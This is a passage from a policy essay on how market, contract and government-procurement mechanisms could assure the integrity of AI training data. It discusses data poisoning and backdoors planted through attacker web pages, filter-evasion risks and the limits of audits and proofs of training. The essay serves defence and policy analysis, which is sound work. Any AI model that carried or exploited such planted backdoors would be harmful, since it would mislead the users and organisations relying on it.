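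Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a much more detailed list of a dataset's contents would leave out the decisions that produced the dataset. Nobody outside the companies knows how their web crawlers find pages or choose which to collect first. Those choices determine how easily an attacker's page gets into the training data, so they matter more for integrity than the total number of words collected.

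Companies also have a good reason to keep some of this secret, because an attacker who knows how a data filter works can write material that passes it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend hiding the details of the filters, and even dividing the work among teams so that no single employee understands the whole system. An auditor can inspect the filters in confidence and publish only a verdict, which informs customers without helping attackers, provided that customers trust the auditor.

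Readers also have no good way to check a summary. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can learn from a document without ever repeating it, and the same passage may appear in several sources, so outsiders can rarely trace a model's answers back to its training data. They distinguish between checking that the developer used the data it listed and checking that it listed everything it used. The second check is the one that matters for poisoning, and it is much harder because the tester has to guess what is missing.

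A court with access to a company's records may still doubt its disclosures. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and the judge called that "rather fanciful" (Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*). Magazine publishers have the advantage of knowing which titles to ask about.

### Security labels for connected devices

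Security labels on internet-connected devices are the closest tested precedent for an integrity label. Someone buying a baby camera can't see whether a stranger could break into it, and may never find out. Some of the harm falls on others, since criminals use hijacked devices to attack websites. The label certifies precautions but can't guarantee that nobody will break in.

Experiments suggest that people would pay for such a label. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of IoT Security Labelling on Consumer Product Choice and Willingness to Pay*, asked people to choose between devices that differed in price, functions and label. Participants preferred labelled devices to unlabelled ones, unless the label implied very weak security. They were generally willing to pay most for premium functions, but with two of the label designs they valued security just as much.

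*Security Update Labels* (Morgner et al., 2020) describes a similar study of more than 1,400 people. How long the maker guaranteed security updates accounted for 8 to 35 percent of the influence on people's choices, depending on the product. The share was highest for products that people already considered risky. An integrity label might therefore matter more on a medical or financial assistant than on a chatbot used for recipes.

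These purchases were hypothetical, but in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) gave 180 people a financial reason to answer honestly and still found that they would pay significantly more for better practices. The largest premium was for storing data in a form that did not identify the owner. The smallest was for multi-step login, which participants found a nuisance. Participants thus rewarded protection that required no effort from them, and data integrity would also require none. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had given participants the information directly.

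Labelling schemes have had mixed results. Singapore launched a cybersecurity labelling scheme with four levels in October 2020. The lower two rely on the manufacturer's own declaration about matters such as passwords and updates, while independent laboratories test products for the upper two. Hundreds of products have received a label, and Finland and Germany recognise the scheme. But Singapore made the lowest level compulsory for home internet routers, so some of these labels were legally required. The number of labelled products also does not show that shoppers pay more for them.

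The American version, the Cyber Trust Mark, stalled before any product carried it, so customers had no chance to respond. The Federal Communications Commission approved the voluntary scheme in March 2024 and chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead it. In 2025 the commission began investigating UL's ties to China, and UL withdrew in December. A voluntary label needs a trusted organisation behind it for years, and a change in political priorities can remove that organisation before manufacturers benefit.

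Britain considered a label for connected devices and then chose minimum standards, which protect buyers who never read labels. Since April 2024, makers of connected devices sold there have had to avoid easily guessed default passwords, provide a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will supply updates.

### What an integrity certificate would have to attest

No test can rule out a backdoor, so a certificate for training data could show only that the provider took particular precautions and that an outsider checked them. The precautions that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would make a reasonable checklist.

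| What the certificate covers | Evidence an auditor would examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | The web address and collection time of each page, the model that wrote each synthetic text, and a log of every later change | A well-documented page may be malicious |
| Access | Logs that nobody can edit unnoticed, storage that prevents overwriting, and approval by at least two people for each change | Two insiders could work together |
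| Filtering | The share of deliberately planted test documents that the filters catch | New kinds of poison may pass |
| Tests by outsiders | Attempts to poison the model, and examination of its internal numbers | The testers may miss a well-hidden trigger |

Hashes would connect these records. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and changing one letter of the file changes the code. An auditor could record a dataset's hash when the provider approves the dataset and compare it with the hash of the dataset used in training. The finished model needs a hash too, because otherwise a provider could certify one model and serve another, or an intruder could swap them.

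Filter tests would show buyers how well a provider blocks malicious documents without revealing how the filters work. Suppose an auditor slips 10,000 marked documents, built like known attacks, into the incoming data, and 20 (0.2 percent) get through. At that rate, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set would have to publish about 125,000. If none got through, the true rate would probably be below 0.03 percent, and the attacker would need to publish more than 800,000. The provider would delete the marked documents before training. The result would apply only to attacks that resemble the auditor's.

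The certificate would also go out of date quickly. Singapore's labels can last up to three years, but AI companies release new models every few months and keep training existing ones on new data. An auditor would have to certify the provider's working methods and then check each new model against them. Providers would resist some of this because many of the controls slow researchers down, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge.

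### Current standards and proofs of training

Existing standards cover parts of the checklist. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how it records the origin and quality of its data. Anthropic and several large cloud companies hold certificates. To issue one, an auditor confirms that the company has a suitable management system and follows it, but does not have to try to poison a model.

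Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) addresses poisoning more directly. Developers who follow it record where public training data came from and how and when they obtained it, because they may discover poisoned data only after training. They also publish hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can detect substitutions. American security agencies and their allies gave similar advice in *AI Data Security* (2025), which recommends digital signatures for trusted versions of a dataset. None of these documents includes a grade that consumers could compare across chatbots.

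A technical proof might one day reduce the need to trust auditors. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a procedure in which the developer gives a verifier its data, its training settings and copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier retrains the model over a few of those intervals and compares the results with the saved copies. Because a model briefly does unusually well on text it has just seen, the verifier can also test a saved copy on the documents listed for that stage to help check whether the developer trained on them.

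The procedure caught many kinds of false account, but sampling can easily miss a small addition. If a developer hid 250 extra documents in one interval and the verifier retrained one interval in a hundred, the verifier would have a 1 percent chance of checking that interval. The verifier also has to see the data, which companies want to keep secret.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove that last difficulty, because they show that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) produced one for the training of an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. Anyone could check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than three months, and leading language models are many thousands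 of times larger.

Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular dataset produced a particular model. It would stop a company from lying about its data and expose an intruder who swapped files just before training. But the proof would still be valid if the dataset already contained an attacker's web pages.

### Who should pay the auditor

For the foreseeable future, then, an integrity certificate would depend on people, and the credit rating agencies show what can happen when companies pay for their own ratings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a remedy. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator, which required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid the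 auditors themselves.

The economists changed the audit rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories for two years. For those factories, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59 percent did. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

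The economists changed several rules at once, so their result does not show that moving the payment to a central fund would have been enough. The repeated measurements may have mattered as much, and they would be harder to copy for AI. A second auditor could re-read access logs or plant a new set of test documents, much as a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, but would probably miss any backdoor that the first auditor missed. A bonus for accuracy would therefore have to depend on the parts of the audit that someone can repeat.

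If AI providers paid into a similar fund, a levy based on revenue would be easier on small companies than a flat fee, which they would have to spread over far fewer users.

The fund alone would not make providers act on the auditors' findings. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could fine a factory or shut it down, and the factories that cleaned up were responding to that threat, not to their customers.

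## Companies and governments as buyers

Like Gujarat's regulator, a large customer can put pressure on a seller, but it does so by refusing to buy without evidence of training data integrity. A bank or a ministry can pay staff to read data records, negotiate contracts and test models, which makes little sense for someone spending $20 a month. A large customer also stands to lose more from a corrupted model than an individual subscriber does.

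### One provider and many competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to one language model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agency money, through fines or lost reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly. Both the provider and the agencies can make accidents rarer by adding training examples.

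The provider first decides how many examples to add, then bargains with each firm separately over a fee. Next, each firm decides how much further training to do for its own use. Finally, the firms compete for customers. At each step, everyone knows what happened earlier.

Let n be the provider's investment and k a firm's own. The firm's protection against accidents is k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because general examples transfer imperfectly to one firm's work. Each firm wants a level of protection K, which is higher when accidents are expensive. It invests only enough to make up the difference, so k = K − n^ρ, or zero if n^ρ is already at least K.

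The provider earns money from safety through its fees. A firm with less safety work left to do gains more from the model, and bargaining gives the provider a share φ of that gain. But the provider bears the whole cost of its investment. With m firms, flat fees and equal training costs for everyone, it invests n = (mφρ)^(1/(1−ρ)). The investment that maximises the companies' combined profit is larger, because φ drops out of the formula.

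In this example, there are ten firms, φ and ρ are both one half, and K is 8. The units are arbitrary, and the table leaves out a small constant for a model's safety before any extra work.

| | Provider decides alone | Best for all the companies together |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's investment | 6.25 | 25 |
| Protection this gives each firm | 2.5 | 5 |
| Each firm's own investment | 5.5 | 3 |
| Total protection per firm | 8 | 8 |
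| Total cost to all 11 companies | 61.25 | 55 |

The larger investment would cost the provider another 18.75 and save the firms 25. Together the firms would be willing to pay for it, but each bargains alone after the provider has spent the money, so the provider would recover only 12.5, half of the saving. Charging by volume instead of a flat fee further weakens the provider's incentive to invest, and volume pricing is common when businesses buy direct access to a model.

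The firms tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. But competition can also reduce total investment, because it lowers firms' profits.

A minimum standard can apply to the provider or to the firms' finished products. If the provider in the example had to invest at least 16, each firm would cut its own investment to 4. Protection would stay at 8, and the total cost would fall to 56 because the provider would do once the work that ten firms would otherwise each do. A minimum of 100 would raise protection to 10 but cost 100, and Tsoy warns that strict rules could push the provider out of the market. A standard for finished products has no effect if it requires protection of 8 or less, because the firms reach 8 anyway. If it requires more, the firms invest more, or stop using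 the model if it becomes too expensive.

Tsoy assumes that the provider's reputation does not suffer when a customer's chatbot misbehaves. This is roughly true if only 1 or 2 percent of users leave after a scandal. Tsoy also extends the model to make the provider liable too. If this only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, investment stays the same and the provider raises its fees to cover its share. New liability increases investment if safety work can prevent most accidents.

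Two other assumptions in Tsoy's model don't fit training data integrity. The firms in the model know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee, but real customers can't see that investment. The firms can also make up for a provider's neglect, whereas a travel agency can't remove planted documents from a dataset it never had. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, so it may help, but it isn't guaranteed to work. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic failures and assumes that accidents become steadily rarer with more training data, an assumption that fits careless advice better than a hidden trigger.

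### What business contracts cover

Some business customers get information about training data. IBM, which sells mainly to companies, has published the sources behind its Granite language models, and its disclosures earned full marks for data in the transparency index. In September 2023 it promised to defend customers against copyright and other intellectual property claims over the models it develops, with no cap on what it would pay. Granite later received a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. IBM also adds cryptographic signatures to its newer model files so that customers can check that nobody altered a file after its release, but this check can't detect whether someone had already corrupted the training data.

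Adobe promoted Firefly, its image generator, as trained on images from known sources. It said it trained the first version on its own stock library, openly licensed work and images whose copyright had expired, and it offered business customers protection against copyright claims. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5 percent of the training images had come from AI generators, including Adobe's competitor Midjourney. Contributors had sold them through Adobe's stock library. Adobe said it had moderated these images, but many customers probably didn't expect a model sold as a safe alternative to be trained on Midjourney's output. An attacker could also submit images to a stock library, so a licence for every image doesn't prove that all of them are harmless.

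An indemnity, a promise to cover customers' legal costs, does not show that a provider has clean records, because a company that can afford to lose some lawsuits can offer one anyway. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all announced copyright indemnities in late 2023, although OpenAI discloses almost nothing about how it acquired its data. In theory, an indemnity can still be a sign of quality, because a provider that knows its sources should expect fewer claims and can offer the promise more cheaply.

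These indemnities also don't cover damage from tampered training data, because they apply only to copyright claims. If a planted flaw in a coding model exposed a bank's customer records, the bank would have to rely on the contract's general terms, which usually limit the supplier's liability to a sum based on recent fees. Customers probably negotiate harder over copyright because copyright owners file public lawsuits, whereas the victims of a backdoor may never find out about it.

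A contract could require the provider to log every change to its training data, share the results of outside attempts to poison its models and tell customers promptly if it found planted material. The provider would owe compensation for breaking these terms even if the customer couldn't trace a particular loss to the breach. Large customers could bargain for such terms if they cared enough, but recent evidence suggests that many businesses have other priorities.

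### Why businesses choose Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report with the House's select committee on China in November, after a seven-month investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. These models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The committees found that companies chose the models for their low cost, near-leading performance and ease of customisation.

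According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. The congressional committees also examined Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

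Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that he preferred Alibaba's Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it is "fast and cheap" (The Wire China, *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off*, 2025). *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more companies were warming to Chinese models by August 2026. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, the largest such family on the sharing site Hugging Face. Alibaba disclosed far less about its data than IBM did in the transparency index, so business users have not kept to the best-documented models.

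Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. A company in that position has no payments to withhold and no contract to give it audit rights or indemnity. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, which could give those users their first chance to ask for integrity terms.

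Running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk that customer data will reach China. This protects confidentiality but not integrity, since any planted behaviour is already in the downloaded weights. Another concern is that, in Tsoy's model, firms that use open-weight models have to do all the extra safety work themselves, and protection is generally lower than when one provider does it for everyone.

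This evidence doesn't prove that businesses are indifferent to integrity. The committees chose companies that had adopted Chinese models, so the cases don't show how many others had refused. A poisoned summary of a support call does less harm than poisoned code, and a sensible buyer may accept more risk for a lower price. Downloading a model also lets a customer examine its weights and keep a copy that the developer can't change. The committees' Republican chairmen want to promote American alternatives, and they emphasise the developers' nationality, which is weak evidence of whether an attacker planted anything in a particular dataset.

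Later customers may not know they are using a Chinese model. The committees point out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. A firm buying that product would need a record of the model's origin before it could ask about the training data.

### What government buyers require

Governments are large customers. More than 60 percent of American federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, according to Banerjee and Aarne. The US Defense Department held 657 AI contracts in August 2023, up from 254 a year earlier.

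The main rules for American agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies buying a language model to request its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report bad answers, and a document summarizing the model, system, or data. Agencies may also ask for details of training that affected accuracy, the model's standing instructions, and the results of the seller's bias tests.

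Sellers write most of these documents about themselves. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo never mentions data poisoning, and it advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. Many agencies also buy through resellers, who can pass on only what the developer is willing to share. National security systems are exempt, although the Pentagon has adopted the same principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that an October memo gave Pentagon buyers templates for requesting the documents and writing the principles into contracts.

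The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, issued its own AI clause in autumn 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model to answer factual questions accurately. They must also report, within seven days, a material change that makes its answers substantially more biased or less truthful. The government may test the model automatically and suspend its use at any time.

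Contractors show compliance through subcontractors' signed statements and records of the checks they made, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A buyer's right to test gives more assurance than a promise, but automated questions are better at finding a broad slant than a backdoor, so a careless seller could pass as well as a careful one.

The GSA clause does give developers one reason to publish their data. Contractors don't have to pass its foreign-control requirements down to a model whose developer releases the architecture, parameters, code and datasets. A model with published parameters but secret data doesn't get this exemption. But the exemption matters little to developers that keep everything secret and face no questions about foreign control.

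American defence law deals with poisoning more directly. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, and lists data poisoning among the supply chain risks the framework must address. Congress told the department to build on existing schemes such as its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which uses outside assessors for many contractors. Before adopting that scheme, the Pentagon relied on contractors' own assurances, and in 2019 its inspector general found that the contractors it examined had not consistently followed the security rules in their contracts.

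Britain's voluntary code on AI security became the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation. A public buyer can require the standard in a tender, but somebody still has to check a supplier's claim to follow it. In the EU, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model contract clauses for AI. The version for high-risk systems follows the AI Act, which requires appropriate measures against the manipulation of training data. Public bodies don't have to use the clauses, and most general chatbots are not high-risk systems.

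| Rule | Does it bind sellers? | What a buyer can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memo | Through new federal contracts, except for national security systems | The seller's documents and, if requested, its own test results |
| GSA clause | In contracts that include it | A promise of reasonable efforts, records of checks on subcontractors and the right to test |
| US defence act | Only once the Pentagon puts its requirements into contracts | Possibly an outside assessment |
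| British code and ETSI standard | Only if a buyer requires them | A promise, unless the buyer also requires an assessment |
| EU model clauses | Only if a public body adopts them | Contractual duties and supporting documents |

None of these rules yet requires a general-purpose AI provider to let an outsider try to poison its training data and report the result.

### How one buyer could protect everyone

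A buyer that demands training data integrity can also benefit customers who don't. Integrity work is largely a fixed cost, and the same underlying model often serves all customers, so a provider that cleans its data for a government has often cleaned it for its free users too.

Suppose a contract earns the provider a profit of V a year and the integrity programme costs C a year. If the provider skips the work, an inspection catches it with probability q, and the provider then loses the contract. The provider does the work if q × V ≥ C, even if ordinary users notice nothing and never threaten to leave.

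OpenAI's Pentagon contract is worth up to $200 million. Even if all of that were a single year's profit, an inspection would need at least a 60 percent chance of catching neglect to justify the hypothetical $120 million programme. Several agencies or large companies could make the programme much easier to justify by asking for the same evidence. A common standard would help them, because separate questionnaires would raise the provider's costs without adding to its reward.

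A buyer's demands don't protect other customers if the provider builds a separate version for that buyer. Amazon and Microsoft already run separate cloud services for American government customers. In 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov and Anthropic launched Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. Extra security around a government copy also comes too late to keep planted documents out of the original training data.

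A leading model is expensive to train from scratch, so a provider would probably use the same pretraining data for its government and public versions. Better filters, access controls and change logs during pretraining would protect both. The private examples that turn a raw model into an assistant are much cheaper to replace, so a provider could check them carefully for one customer but not for the rest.

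The effect on other users also depends on what the buyer demands. If a government insisted that every training document have a known origin, a provider might train a separate, smaller model that met the requirement, to avoid weakening its main product, or it might give up the contract. Demands that don't reduce the public model's capability are therefore more likely to help other users.

### The American rules for secure software

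American software rules offer a partial test of whether government purchasing can improve security. In 2020, attackers linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software. As many as 18,000 public and private customers downloaded the update. In May 2021, President Biden issued an order that used federal purchasing to demand more secure software.

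In 2022, OMB began requiring agencies to obtain signed statements from software producers that they followed NIST's secure development practices. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*, a common form for these statements was meant to standardise how the government evaluated its software supply chain. The final form appeared in March 2024, and agencies had to start collecting it that year.

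A company that changed its development process so it could truthfully sign the form would have improved the product for its other customers too, at least if it sold them the same software. The rule could therefore protect other buyers, but its effect on them is hard to separate from that of the SolarWinds attack, which also led private companies to demand better security. The requirement that agencies collect statements on all covered software was also short-lived. It took effect in September 2024, and OMB withdrew it in January 2026.

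The statements were weak evidence in any case, because producers vouched for themselves. A company that already followed the practices could sign without improving anything, and a careless one could sign and hope that nobody checked. American law punishes false claims to the government, sometimes even when nobody can show that an attack resulted. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies equipment with security weaknesses and misrepresented its cybersecurity. A signed statement about training data could create a similar risk for an AI provider, but investigators would still need records or a whistleblower to show that it was false.

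OMB's reasons for ending the requirement are a warning for anyone designing a similar one for AI. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form but no longer have to (Mondaq, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*). *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) makes each agency head responsible for securing the products on that agency's network. An agency with skilled staff may now ask better questions than those on the form, but a seller facing many different demands has less reason to change its whole development process.

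A provider deciding whether to build expensive systems for tracking training data would have to consider that the next administration could drop the rule that makes them worth the cost. The demand would be more durable if private customers copied the government's terms into their own contracts.

### The danger of government slant

If one buyer's demands can improve a model for everyone, they can also distort it. The OMB memo implements President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that models must not favour. Opponents of the administration would define neutrality and dogma differently, and whether a model passes can depend on which test questions an agency chooses.

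The memo also treats the US federal government differently from other governments. Agencies that want extra assurance can ask a seller about training done outside the United States and about changes made to comply with any government's regulations except US federal ones. The answers could reveal a slant that China had required, but the second question would not cover changes a developer had made to satisfy the US federal government.

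Companies have pushed back on the GSA's AI clause with some success. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the summer draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The final clause mostly dropped that phrase and a ban on embedding partisan judgements, but it kept the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government".

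A provider doesn't need an explicit order to respond to such terms. If it could lose a large contract by failing an unpublished test, it might make its training data more agreeable to the current administration and sell the resulting model to all its customers. Companies had also recently seen the government break publicly with a supplier. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the GSA published its first draft after the government's split with Anthropic.

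A slant of this kind could pass an integrity audit, as DeepSeek's censorship could. The OMB memo contains one useful protection. It allows developers to build in partisan judgements only if a user asks for them or can readily see them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. If the government published its test questions after use, outsiders could judge whether the tests were neutral, but providers could then train their models on the old questions.

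Purchasing rules leave less room for political pressure when they cover how a provider handles data rather than what its model says. An agency can ask who can change the training data, whether the logs are complete, and how many planted test documents the filters caught, without taking a position on diversity policy.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing some of this work as a public service instead of making it a condition of sale. They want intelligence agencies to test AI companies' defences against intruders, private security firms to try poisoning leading models, and NIST to write voluntary guidance. These exercises could produce better evidence than any document a seller writes about itself. Intelligence agencies would also learn a great deal about the weaknesses of commercial AI systems, and other customers would have to trust them not to exploit that knowledge.
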